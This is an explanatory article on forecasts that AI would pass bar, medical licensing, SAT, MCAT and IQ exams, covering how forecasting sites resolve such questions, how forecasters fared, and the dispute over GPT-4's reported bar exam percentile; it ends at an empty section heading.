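# Forecasts of AI passing bar, medical licensing and other exams

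## What an exam forecast must specify

Exam forecasts are predictions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will pass an exam made for people, or score near the top of it, by some date. Since about 2017, users of public forecasting websites have made such predictions about the bar exam (which most US law graduates must pass to practise), medical licensing exams and IQ tests. Some of them gave a probability and others gave a date.

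Candidates for bar, medical licensing and similar exams register, show identification and sit in a supervised room. AI systems do none of this. Developers and researchers usually test a model on exam questions themselves and publish the result. Whether that result fulfils a forecast that AI will pass depends on the resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a forecasting question as yes, no, a date or a number.

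### How Metaculus and Manifold settle a question

Metaculus collects forecasts without betting. Users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or spread their probability over a range of dates or numbers. The site combines these into a community prediction, the median of users' forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. On a date question, a median of June 2030 means that forecasters, taken together, think the event is equally likely to come before or after that month. The site also shows the 25th and 75th percentiles, which mark the middle half of the probability.

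Only administrators can resolve a Metaculus question. They treat its resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract", and the criteria take precedence over the background section. If a question can't be answered, they resolve it as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Before April 2023 the site used "Ambiguous" for both cases, so that label on an older exam question may only mean that the question was badly written.

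Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana. Users buy shares in an outcome, each worth one mana if that outcome occurs, so a Yes share priced at 0.70 mana implies a 70% probability. A market's creator normally resolves it, using their own judgement, and may also bet in it. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances. A market can also resolve to N/A, which cancels it, returns traders' mana and takes back any profit from earlier sales. Manifold now limits that option to moderators and staff, but the older rules in its *Market details* let creators use it themselves. A "Yes" on Manifold may therefore rest on one user's reading of a loosely worded question. Unless the criteria are precise or the creator has explained the decision, it is weaker evidence about AI than a "Yes" on Metaculus.

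### The exams

The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) is the lawyers' licensing exam in most US states. In 2025, 41 jurisdictions (states, the District of Columbia and the Virgin Islands) used it, according to *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, a page from The Bar Examiner, the magazine of the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam. The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, makes up half the score. The Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) makes up 30%, and the Multistate Performance Test (MPT), in which candidates draft documents such as legal memos, makes up 20%. The exam takes twelve hours over two days, according to *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, which tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model on all three components. It is scored out of 400 points, and each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark, which in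 2025 ranged from 260 to 270.

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three steps, and candidates may take Step 3 only after passing the other two. The formats below come from USMLE's *2026 Bulletin of Information* (2025) and the pass marks from USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*.

| Step | Subject | Format | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Basic sciences | About 280 multiple-choice questions, one day | Pass/fail only since January 2022 |
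| Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) | Care of patients under supervision | About 318 multiple-choice questions, one day | 218 |
| Step 3 | Unsupervised practice | About 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 simulated cases, two days | 200 |

Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, admits anyone who scores at or above the 98th percentile on a standard intelligence test. It doesn't state the cutoff as an IQ score because tests use different scales. A score of 132 on one test can equal 148 on another, according to Mensa International's *Getting your IQ tested FAQs*.

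### Raw scores, scaled scores and percentiles

Suppose a candidate answers 70 of an exam's 100 questions correctly, for a raw score of 70. If the spring paper was harder than the autumn one, 70 correct answers show more skill in spring, so the examiner might convert them to 150 points in spring and 145 in autumn. These converted figures are scaled scores, which are meant to make results from different sittings comparable. Examiners call this adjustment for difficulty equating.

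A percentile is the percentage of test-takers in a stated comparison group who scored lower, so the same answers can earn different percentiles in different groups. Suppose 200 people took the invented exam for the first time and 120 of them scored below 150. A score of 150 is then at the 60th percentile among first-time takers. If another 100 people were repeating the exam after failing it, and 90 of them scored below 150, the same score is at the 90th percentile among repeaters. Among all 300 test-takers, it is at the 70th.

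A judge can use these terms to check five points in the criteria: the version of the exam, the conditions, the grading, the threshold and the evidence. Stricter wording is not always better. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argued that the more precisely an author specifies the rules, the more likely they are to drift from the headline question that people cared about. Exam questions face this problem from the first point, the version of the exam.

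### Which version of the exam

The strictest choice is a live sitting, with the real paper on the real day, but the admission rules for the licensing exams exclude AI systems. USMLE accepts only enrolled students and graduates of recognised medical schools, and USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting* forbids taking a Step for any reason other than to pass. An applicant earns a UBE score only by taking all the components in one jurisdiction at one sitting. A forecast question that requires an official score would therefore resolve No however capable the models became, unless an examiner made an exception.

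A forecast must also specify whether an exam assembled from past papers counts. Katz and colleagues took the essay and performance questions from the July 2022 bar exam, which state bars post online. For the multiple-choice half, they used an NCBE practice exam made up of questions from earlier sittings. Together these made a full-length Uniform Bar Exam, but no human candidate had ever sat it in that form. If a forecast says only "the Uniform Bar Exam", a judge could accept this version or reject it because it isn't a single actual paper.

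Practice questions are the least strict test a forecast can specify. The USMLE keeps its live questions confidential but offers more than 100 free sample questions for each Step. This is a much smaller set than the roughly 280 questions in a real Step 1, and the examiner chose the samples to familiarise candidates with the exam.

Long-range questions about the bar exam must also account for the exam being replaced. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people took the new exam in July 2026, and NCBE's *NextGen Bar Exam Jurisdictions* gives February 2028 as the last sitting of the old one. The new exam has a scale of 500 to 750 and no separate multiple-choice score, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*. NCBE is not releasing the written questions from July 2026. A forecasting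 question about "270 on the UBE" by 2030 needs a clause covering the change, or Metaculus administrators might have to annul it.

### Under what conditions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that a human candidate would have to work out. The risk is greatest with published exam papers and free sample questions, which are the materials outsiders can get. A strict criterion would allow only questions published after the model's training ended. If the criterion doesn't address contamination, a high score settles the forecast even if the model recalled the answers.

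Some forecast questions cover this with a ban on cheating. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve a perfect score on the MCAT without cheating*, a market on the US medical school entrance test, defines cheating to include seeing the questions or answers in advance and getting any outside help during the test. A web search would clearly disqualify a model under that wording. It is less clear whether a model has seen questions "in advance" if old ones were in its training data, and on Manifold the market's creator would have to decide.

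The number of attempts a model gets matters as much as the tools it can use. The USMLE excludes anyone who has attempted a Step four times without passing, while a laboratory can run a model on the same exam as often as it likes and report any of the runs. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work by some of their group, on the MBE alone, in which an older OpenAI model's headline result of 50.3% correct came from the best combination of prompt and settings. The averages were between 42% and 46%. If the criteria require only that a model "achieve" a score, its best run is enough. Requiring that score on average, or on a first attempt, could change the forecast's resolution from Yes to No.

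Smaller kinds of help are easy to miss. In the GPT-4 study, the researchers gave the model each essay question one sub-question at a time, lightly reworded into full sentences, because this produced more detailed answers. Human candidates get the whole question at once. A criterion of "the same conditions as human test-takers" would exclude the run for that reason alone. That is probably stricter than most forecasters intended.

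### Who grades the answers

Anyone with the answer key can grade multiple-choice questions, but written answers leave more room for disagreement. On the UBE, graders in each jurisdiction mark the essays, and NCBE then scales those marks to the MBE and calculates the total. Outsiders can imitate the grading with lawyers and model answers, but they have to estimate the scaling. A forecast could strictly require experienced bar graders who do not know which answers came from a machine, or more loosely accept the developer's own marking. On an exam where writing counts for half the points, a generous grader can turn a narrow fail into a pass.

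Step 3 of the USMLE includes simulated cases that run on special software and count toward the score, so a model that has answered only the multiple-choice questions has not completed the exam, whoever marks them. For IQ tests, American Mensa's *Qualifying Score FAQ* requires a neutral and qualified third party to give the test in a traditional setting, under conditions that fit the group its publisher used to set the norms. Mensa International does not accept online tests at all. A forecast that an AI will "qualify for Mensa" is therefore almost impossible to fulfill on a strict reading, though a published score on a suitable test would satisfy a looser one.

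### Which threshold, and against whom

"Pass" is a nearly exact term for the USMLE because each scored Step has one recommended national passing mark. The mark is set by level of proficiency, so no fixed share of candidates has to fail. Candidates typically need about 60% of the questions right, but that share varies from form to form, and a raw 61% on sample questions does not prove a pass. The score guidelines from USMLE (2024) put the standard error of measurement for official scores at about 5 points on Steps 2 and 3, meaning that roughly two thirds of a candidate's results would fall within 5 points of their true level. A UBE forecast must also specify where the score has to pass, because a 265 passed in nine of the 41 jurisdictions in 2025 and failed in the other 32. Passing in every UBE jurisdiction requires a score of 270.

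"Top 10%" is much less firm, since it depends on who else sat the exam. The Bar Examiner publishes the spread of UBE scores for each sitting in ten-point bands, and from these anyone can work out the following for 2025:

| UBE score | Share of February takers below it | Share of July takers below it |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 85% | 51% |
| 300 | 91% | 62% |
| 330 | 99% | 92% |

A score of 300 was in the top 10% in February, but in July the top 10% started at nearly 330. Differences between the two groups of candidates explain much of the gap. According to The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026), 61% of candidates across all US bar exams in February 2025 were repeating the test, compared with 19% in July. Over the whole year, 34% of repeaters passed, compared with 76% of first-time takers.

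That table also does not separate first-time takers or those who passed from other candidates, so no official figure can settle a forecast about the top 10% of either group. Someone must estimate the percentile, and others can dispute the estimate, as happened with GPT-4's bar exam result. A pass mark needs no estimate because the jurisdiction announces the number. "Pass" is therefore the safer threshold to forecast when an examiner publishes no percentiles for the group in question.

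The USMLE program publishes percentile tables for Steps 2 and 3 that compare scores with those of first-time takers from accredited US and Canadian medical schools. A score of 240 is at the 26th percentile on Step 2 CK and the 79th on Step 3. It now reports Step 1 only as pass or fail, so "top 10% on Step 1" has no current official meaning. Mensa's threshold is a percentile of the general population, a far less selective group than medical students. American Mensa tells candidates only whether they qualified on its admission test, not their percentile rank, so an official result could not settle a forecast about the top 1%.

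### What evidence counts, and by when

A loose criterion accepts a developer's announcement or a report in a reputable newspaper, while a strict one requires confirmation from the examiner or published answers that others can mark again. Under its *Question writing* guidance, Metaculus rejects most questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so it has a practical reason to prefer a published number to a new investigation of how someone got it.

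Second-hand reports can misstate which exam a score covers. Oranje (2023), then head of assessment programs at NCBE, which writes the exam, described OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4 as a score on the MBE, but OpenAI had given it for the whole UBE. Anyone judging a forecast should therefore check the original announcement before relying on a press report.

A forecast must also specify which date counts, because a laboratory may run an exam in December and publish the result in March. Metaculus resolves a question about when something will happen to the date the event met the criteria, even if the proof arrives later, but the MCAT market requires a credible source to confirm the result before the deadline, so the March publication would come too late. Pass marks can also change. Washington State has lowered its UBE pass mark to 260 and opened admission to people who had scored 260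 to 265 there since July 2020, which turned old fails into passes. A forecast can avoid this problem by naming the pass mark in force on a given date.

Finally, the criteria must specify how the forecast resolves if no one reports a result, because developers don't have to test their models on any particular exam. The MCAT market resolves No if no AI has achieved a perfect score by the deadline and N/A if there is no substantial evidence either way, so both clauses apply if nobody runs the test.

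## What forecasters predicted and how the questions came out

### The bar exam

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), the legal scholars Bommarito and Katz forecast a date range for AI passing the bar. They had just tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a practice Multistate Bar Examination bought from the National Conference of Bar Examiners. They chose a paid exam because the model was unlikely to have been trained on it.

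"GPT Takes the Bar Exam" reports GPT-3.5's results on 107 sample exams, run with different prompts and model settings. Most of the seven prompt styles gave similar scores, but asking the model to rank its top three answers did substantially better and produced the headline score of 50.3%. Guessing would give 25%, and the average student gets 68%, according to NCBE. GPT-3.5 nearly matched students in Evidence (63% against 65%) but fell far behind them in Criminal Law and Procedure (35% against 71%).

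Bommarito and Katz thought it "quite possible" that a language model would pass the exam within "0-18 months", partly because of how well the model ranked the answers. The correct answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time and its top three 88% of the time, compared with 50% and 75% for random ranking. A model with no knowledge of an area of law wouldn't rank the options that well, so they suspected that the exam's deliberately confusing wording caused some of the errors. They also cited anecdotal evidence about GPT-4, then unreleased, and about a family of open models called Bloom.

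OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three months later, on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed its score on a simulated UBE as 298 out of 400, above the pass mark in every jurisdiction. The next day, *In January, ChatGPT Failed The Bar* (2023), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noted that the low end of the estimate had proved accurate.

That is fair, but the forecast was easy to satisfy, so it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Bommarito and Katz attached no probability to it, and their time range started at zero, so any pass before mid-2024 would have counted. They wrote of passing the MBE in one place and "the Bar" in another, though GPT-4's result satisfied either reading. Both men were also close to the outcome, since they then helped to run the bar exam on GPT-4. The episode is still good evidence of how fast the models improved.

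Nobody is assigned to resolve a forecast made in a paper. GPT-4's score alone does not resolve any Metaculus or Manifold question about the bar exam or the USMLE.

### The math SAT

The SAT is a US college entrance test with a mathematics score of up to 800. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* asked whether this would happen by 2025. On 30 December 2024, the question had 394 forecasters and a community prediction of 70%, with a range of 62% to 80%. It had closed to new forecasts and was awaiting resolution.

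GPT-4's SAT score had been public for 21 months by then. That score alone doesn't show that the question resolved Yes, because "credibly well" has no specific score attached and a forecasting question's resolution criteria can include conditions that aren't in its title.

Another Metaculus question shows how much those conditions matter. In January 2020 the Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which a single system would meet several criteria at once. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early version of the wording, which has four:

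- The system reliably passes a Turing test (a test of whether judges can tell it from a human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a Winograd challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020.

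The SAT clause also requires the system to work only from images of the exam pages and to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The system may train on other mathematics problems if they are arguably distinct from SAT exams.

GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT Math, which OpenAI placed at about the 89th percentile. The clause gives 600 as the 75th-percentile score for 2016, so GPT-4 cleared the threshold easily. The other conditions are harder to check.

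| Condition in the SAT clause | What OpenAI reported | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 700 out of 800, about the 89th percentile | Yes, on OpenAI's scoring |
| Full mathematics section, SAT from about 2015–2020 | For its exams generally, recent official papers or practice papers from 2022–2023 study books | Unproved |
| Images of the exam pages only | Questions as text, with images added where a question needed them | No, not in this test |
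| Fewer than ten SAT exams in training | 7% of this test's questions found in the training data, with no count of SAT exams | Unproved |

The training limit is the hardest condition for an outsider to verify. OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and searched for them in the model's main training data. It counted a question as contaminated if any string matched. This method can miss a slightly reworded question, and OpenAI did not run the check on the much smaller dataset it later used for fine-tuning.

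Removing the contaminated questions lowered GPT-4's score from 710 to 700, and OpenAI reported the lower figure. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4's result did not depend on having seen this particular test. It doesn't show how many other SAT exams were in the training data, and OpenAI withheld details of how it built the dataset. Since released SAT papers and practice tests are common online, the number was probably above ten. If so, the clause excludes GPT-4 regardless of its score, as well as most other models trained on large amounts of web text.

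In OpenAI's test, each multiple-choice prompt also included worked answers from an exam of similar format, which a student wouldn't have in an exam room. The clause doesn't address this. OpenAI was stricter about the number of attempts. It adjusted its method on one set of papers, then ran each final paper once, apart from reruns of two other exams after a bug.

The criteria offer a way around some of these gaps by accepting a "confident credible statement" from the developers that a system can satisfy them. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. But GPT-4's reported score of 700 is not such a statement, because it doesn't show that GPT-4 could get that score from page images after seeing fewer than ten SATs. Some later quotations of the SAT clause omit the training limit, so a judge should use the live text of the question.

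Even a perfect SAT result would meet only one of the criteria. The Turing test is also demanding, because Metaculus administrators have read the Loebner clause as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. In August 2025, the Metaculus community prediction from 1,674 forecasters was 19 April 2027, with the middle 50% of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030. By late October 2025, with about 1,700 forecasters, the prediction had moved to 17 October 2027 and the question was still open. The date depends on the last criterion to be met, so it gives almost no information about when forecasters expected AI to meet the SAT criterion.

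### A perfect MCAT score

Manifold's two markets on a perfect MCAT score differ only in their deadlines. The market on a perfect score before 2030 stood at 70% in April 2025, with four traders. The market with the 2035 deadline stood at 87% in November 2024, with 16 traders.

Together, these prices imply a 17% chance that the first perfect score comes between 2030 and the end of 2034. If no AI had achieved one by 2030, the chance of it happening in the next five years would be 17 in 30, or about 57%. That figure is not very reliable, because the prices are five months apart and come from a handful of people betting play money, and one trader could have moved the 2030 market a long way.

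Neither deadline has passed, although either market could resolve Yes early. Under the criteria, confirmation can come from the Association of American Medical Colleges (which runs the MCAT), an academic institution involved in developing the AI, or a reputable media outlet. The criteria don't define "perfect". On an exam with scaled scores, a candidate may be able to miss a question and still get the top score, so the market's creator might have to decide whether "perfect" means the highest scaled score or no wrong answers.

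### The bet on economics midterms

In *AI Bet!* (2023), the economics professor Bryan Caplan set out his wager with Matthew Barnett, who was researching AI trends at Epoch AI. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's latest labour economics midterm. Caplan doubted that much better results were coming soon, because he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. A commenter replied that anyone who applies that rate will usually be right but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

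Under their bet, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades the answers on the same scale as his students' work. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five of the six, with an A- counting as an A. Otherwise Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid in advance.

Caplan and Barnett's bet is more precise than most exam questions on public sites because it fixes the exams, the number of attempts, the threshold and the deadline. Its weak point is the grading, since Caplan grades the answers knowing that a machine wrote them and has bet money on the result. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out an exam and replace it with the previous midterm. If he throws out more than four exams, the bet is off. The terms don't address contamination of the training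 data, though using recent exams reduces the risk if Caplan hasn't published them.

Later in 2023 GPT-4 earned an A on one of Caplan's midterms. Some of his readers thought this had effectively decided the bet. Others pointed out that GPT-4 had done best on questions about what a well-known economist thought, where a model's memory gives it an advantage over students. One reader replaced those marks with the average for the remaining questions and got 63.5, still narrowly an A. Another noted that standard economics questions and their answers are widely available online.

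The bet requires As on five out of six exams, so a single A does not meet its terms. The improvement from a D to an A took a few months on that one exam, though the bet had allowed six years.

### Were forecasters too slow?

GPT-4's bar exam and midterm results suggest that AI improved faster than people expected, but there was no crowd forecast to compare either result with. The MATH and MMLU benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models) provide a better check. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level.

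The earliest forecasts were much too low. In 2021, forecasters on Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform, expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7%. The actual best score was 50.3%, set by Google's Minerva model, up from a previous record of about 7%.

Forecasters had a second chance in the summer of 2022, when several groups predicted the best scores for later dates. By 30 June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had taken the one on MMLU to 86.4%. The groups did not all make the same mistake:

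- **Metaculus users** came close on both benchmarks.
- **Hypermind forecasters** had a median of only 72.5% for MMLU in July 2022, although combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%. The result fell far outside their range.
- **Superforecasters**, people with strong records on general questions, took part in a separate tournament. Their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. The record passed that level a year early.
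- **AI experts** in the same tournament did better than the superforecasters, perhaps because more of them had heard about Minerva in time.

Being too slow was therefore a fault of particular groups, and two benchmarks are too few to rank those groups with confidence.

A later Metaculus forecast looks almost perfect. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked what the record would be by 2025. The community prediction from 76 forecasters was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. The forecasters were also fairly confident, with the middle half of their probability between 92.9% and 97.2%.

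But that was the crowd's final prediction, which gave more weight to recent forecasts. The question was open from December 2021 until 1 January 2025, so by the end users could see three years of published scores. Their accuracy shows that they followed the evidence well, but not that anyone in 2021 expected 95%. The Hypermind forecast from that year suggests that many people would have found such a figure absurd.

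Forecasters also disagreed about whether models should be allowed to use code on MATH. In August 2023 researchers reported a score of 84.3%, almost 15 points above the June record, using a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One forecaster, who had helped collect human scores for the benchmark, objected that the people tested had worked without calculators, and that many contest problems become far easier when a program can try 1,000 options. Another replied that nothing in the Metaculus question ruled code out.

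Even a numerical question can take time to settle. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) asked 60 forecasters to predict the best score as of each of a series of dates. It closed in June 2025 and was due to resolve in August, but was still unresolved that October.

More recently, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts from a survey, made about a year ahead, with 2025 results on five benchmarks. None of the five is an exam made for people, but the comparison can still show whether forecasters kept underestimating AI progress.

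| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Forecasters had predicted large jumps on every benchmark, including a twentyfold rise on FrontierMath, and these mostly happened. By this point, forecasters were no longer consistently underestimating AI progress.

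On one exam-like question, by contrast, forecasters clearly overestimated AI. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and its "SAT-style" score deducts marks for wrong answers. In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, the Metaculus user elifland (2022) asked for the best score on its harder questions by 1 January 2025. The 36 forecasters together predicted 80.6, and the result was 69.7. The middle half of their probability ran from 71.4 to 89.3, so the result fell just below that range. A well-calibrated crowd should see a quarter of its results fall below such a range, so the miss was not extreme.

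The published resolution doesn't explain why the best reported score was 69.7. It seems more likely that few developers had tested strong models on QuALITY and published the scores than that the models of late 2024 were worse at this task than forecasters expected. Models had improved rapidly on other tests of reading and knowledge, and the question could count only reported scores. Forecasters also don't seem to have treated 69.7 as a ceiling. In late 2025, the 11 people forecasting the same score for 2030 had a median forecast of about 97. Running a late-2024 model on the hard questions would settle the matter, but until someone does, 69.7 is weak evidence about what the models could do.

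## GPT-4's bar exam score and the dispute over its percentile

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, at about the 90th percentile. The score has held up fairly well, although the essay half was graded informally. The percentile has not held up, because it matches a February sitting in which most candidates were repeating the exam. Compared with first-time candidates, GPT-4 falls to about the 62nd percentile.

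### How GPT-4 got its score

OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal AI company, and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, tested GPT-4 on the bar exam. Katz and colleagues described the test in a draft paper the same month.

For the MBE, the researchers gave GPT-4 one question at a time, told it to answer as if it were taking the bar exam, and asked it to rank its top three choices. A second version of the prompt also asked for a justification and a legal citation. They ran each version three times at each of three temperature settings, which control how random the model's answers are, for a total of 18 runs. GPT-4 averaged 75.7% correct, compared with 68% for the average student and 49.2% for ChatGPT. It did best in Contracts (88.1%) and worst in Civil Procedure (61.1%), and fell below the student average only in Torts and Constitutional Law.

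The written half consisted of six essays and two performance tests. A tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, who both co-wrote the paper, marked the answers out of six by comparing them with good answers from real candidates published by state bars. Most jurisdictions treat a four as a pass. GPT-4's essay marks ranged from 5.0 in Evidence to 3.5 in Civil Procedure. Its worst errors included miscalculating how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many law students also get wrong.

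| Component | GPT-4's result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| MBE | 75.7% correct | 157 out of 200 |
| Essays (MEE) | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 out of 120 |
| Performance tests (MPT) | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 out of 80 |
| Total | | 297 out of 400 |

OpenAI's figure is 298, one point higher than the draft's 297, with 158 points on the MBE and 140 on the written half. According to a footnote in the draft, 297 reflects the average run, and the best combination of prompt and settings would bring the total to 298 or more.

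### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI cited score distributions for the SAT, the GRE (a graduate school entrance test) and several other exams, but none for the bar exam. Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in a footnote of their draft, for readers unfamiliar with UBE scores. They referred to an online chart "from a recent exam administration", on which GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile". OpenAI went slightly further and put the score in the top 10%.

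That May, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the figure, as Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported. He had noticed that GPT-4's bar result was out of line with its results on other exams. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored at about the 54th percentile on GRE Writing, and neither did well on two advanced high school English exams. But on the bar exam, which is half writing, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 10th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 90th.

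Martínez and the original researchers agreed that converting GPT-4's score to a percentile was difficult, because NCBE did not then publish the distribution of UBE scores. The best-known substitutes came from Illinois, which issued percentile charts for its own bar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. Even the most favourable chart, for February 2019, puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, so GPT-4's 298 falls just short of the top 10%.

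That chart is a poor guide because the Illinois exam was similar but not identical to the UBE, and because its February sittings had a high share of repeaters, as is usual for that month. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-time candidates. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, GPT-4's score ranks lower, at about the 68th percentile.

More recent data support Martínez on this point. The Bar Examiner's UBE score bands for 2025 put a 298 at roughly the 90th percentile in February and the 60th in July. These are real UBE scores, so the gap isn't peculiar to the old Illinois exam.

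### Recalculating the percentile

July candidates still include some repeaters, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-timers and among those who passed. He had no published distribution for either group and had to build one:

1. **The mean.** First-time candidates average 143.8 on the MBE. NCBE scales the written half to the MBE, so he assumed the same mean for it. Together they give 287.6.
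2. **The spread.** For each half, he took the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) from NCBE's published MBE scores for July. For the total, he inferred it from New York's pass mark and pass rate.
3. **The curve.** He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and counted the share below GPT-4's score.
4. **Those who passed.** He removed every total below 270, the most common pass mark, and counted again. For each half, he removed scores below 135.

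The second step, estimating the standard deviation, needs the most care. New York's pass mark of 266 is 21.6 points below the mean. If 26% of candidates fail, a normal curve puts the pass mark 0.64 standard deviations below the mean, so one standard deviation is 21.6/0.64, or about 34 points. If only 24% fail, it is about 31 points, so a small change in the pass rate noticeably changes the result. The method also combines a national mean with one state's pass rate, and New York's candidates may not be typical.

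With a standard deviation of 34, GPT-4's 298 is 0.31 standard deviations above the mean, and 62% of first-timers score lower. Martínez's estimates for each group were:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | MBE | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

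The abstract of his paper puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but his results section puts it at the 45th. Both are slightly below the middle of that group. The percentile depends on the assumed spread of scores. With a standard deviation of 34, about 30% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% score below 298, so the 32% in between make up 46% of the 70% who pass. With a standard deviation of 31, the same calculation gives 48%. The abstract's figure may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which estimated the spread from Illinois scores.

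The 15th percentile for writing is less certain. Martínez's method leaves out candidates who scored below 135 on the written half but passed by making up the points on the MBE. Martínez acknowledged that it was implausible to assume there were no such candidates, and argued that the errors would balance out across the two halves. The true figure for the written half alone is probably a few points higher than 15.

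The right comparison group depends on the claim. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez preferred first-time test takers, or only those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. That is sensible for judging ability, but OpenAI wrote only of "test takers", which literally includes repeaters. A forecast with the same wording would leave whoever judges it to choose between the February and July exams.

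Even a percentile among lawyers would be a rough measure of legal skill, because bar candidates gain almost nothing from points above the pass mark and many could presumably score higher if they had to. Martínez compared the bar exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile, where a recruit who can already run one has little reason to train for a faster time.

Even by Martínez's estimates, GPT-4 scored 60 percentile points above GPT-3.5, which was at about the 2nd percentile among first-time test takers.

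### Testing the score itself

Martínez also repeated the MBE test, using official questions and the same two prompts. He added two temperature settings and ran each combination five times, for 50 runs. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, compared with the original 75.7%, and temperature made no significant difference.

Larger changes to the prompt had a larger effect. GPT-4 got 70.9% of questions right, or about 150 scaled points, when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5%, or about 164, when given sample questions with worked explanations. If the written score stays at 140, the totals are 290 and 304, roughly the 53rd and 69th percentiles among first-time takers, so better prompting alone would not have put GPT-4 in the top 10% of that group.

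The written score is much harder to defend. Official graders are trained, work from a detailed guide to each question, and first mark 30 essays blind to check that they agree with one another. The two authors who graded GPT-4 reported none of these steps. They relied on published good answers, and Maryland's bar examiners describe theirs as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. Because the marks those answers received aren't public, the answers are an unreliable standard for deciding between a 4 and a 5.

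The conversion of GPT-4's written score to scaled points is also a shortcut. Its 140 points match a simple proportion, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of the 200 available points is 140. In a real sitting, the points depend on how other candidates' essays were marked. The shortcut is reasonable near the pass mark, since a 4 converts to 133 points, about half of the 266 needed in New York, but it is too rough to give a precise percentile.

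To show how much this matters, Martínez supposed that GPT-4 deserved 9 points less for its writing. He wrote that it would then fall to the 31st percentile among July takers, the 24th among first-timers and below the 5th among licensed lawyers. These percentiles fit only the written half of the exam, though a reader could easily take them as covering the whole. The reduced written score, 131, is at about the 24th percentile on his curve for first-timers. The total would be 289, still slightly above the first-timers' mean and at about the 52nd percentile.

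GPT-4's pass is much less doubtful than its percentile. With 158 points from the MBE, it needed only 112 from the written half to reach 270. That is an average mark of about 3.4 by the same conversion, and even its weakest essay received a 3.5. GPT-4 would have failed only if the graders had overmarked every answer by almost a full mark. Martínez also accepted the pass, writing that the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to change the conclusion.

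### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

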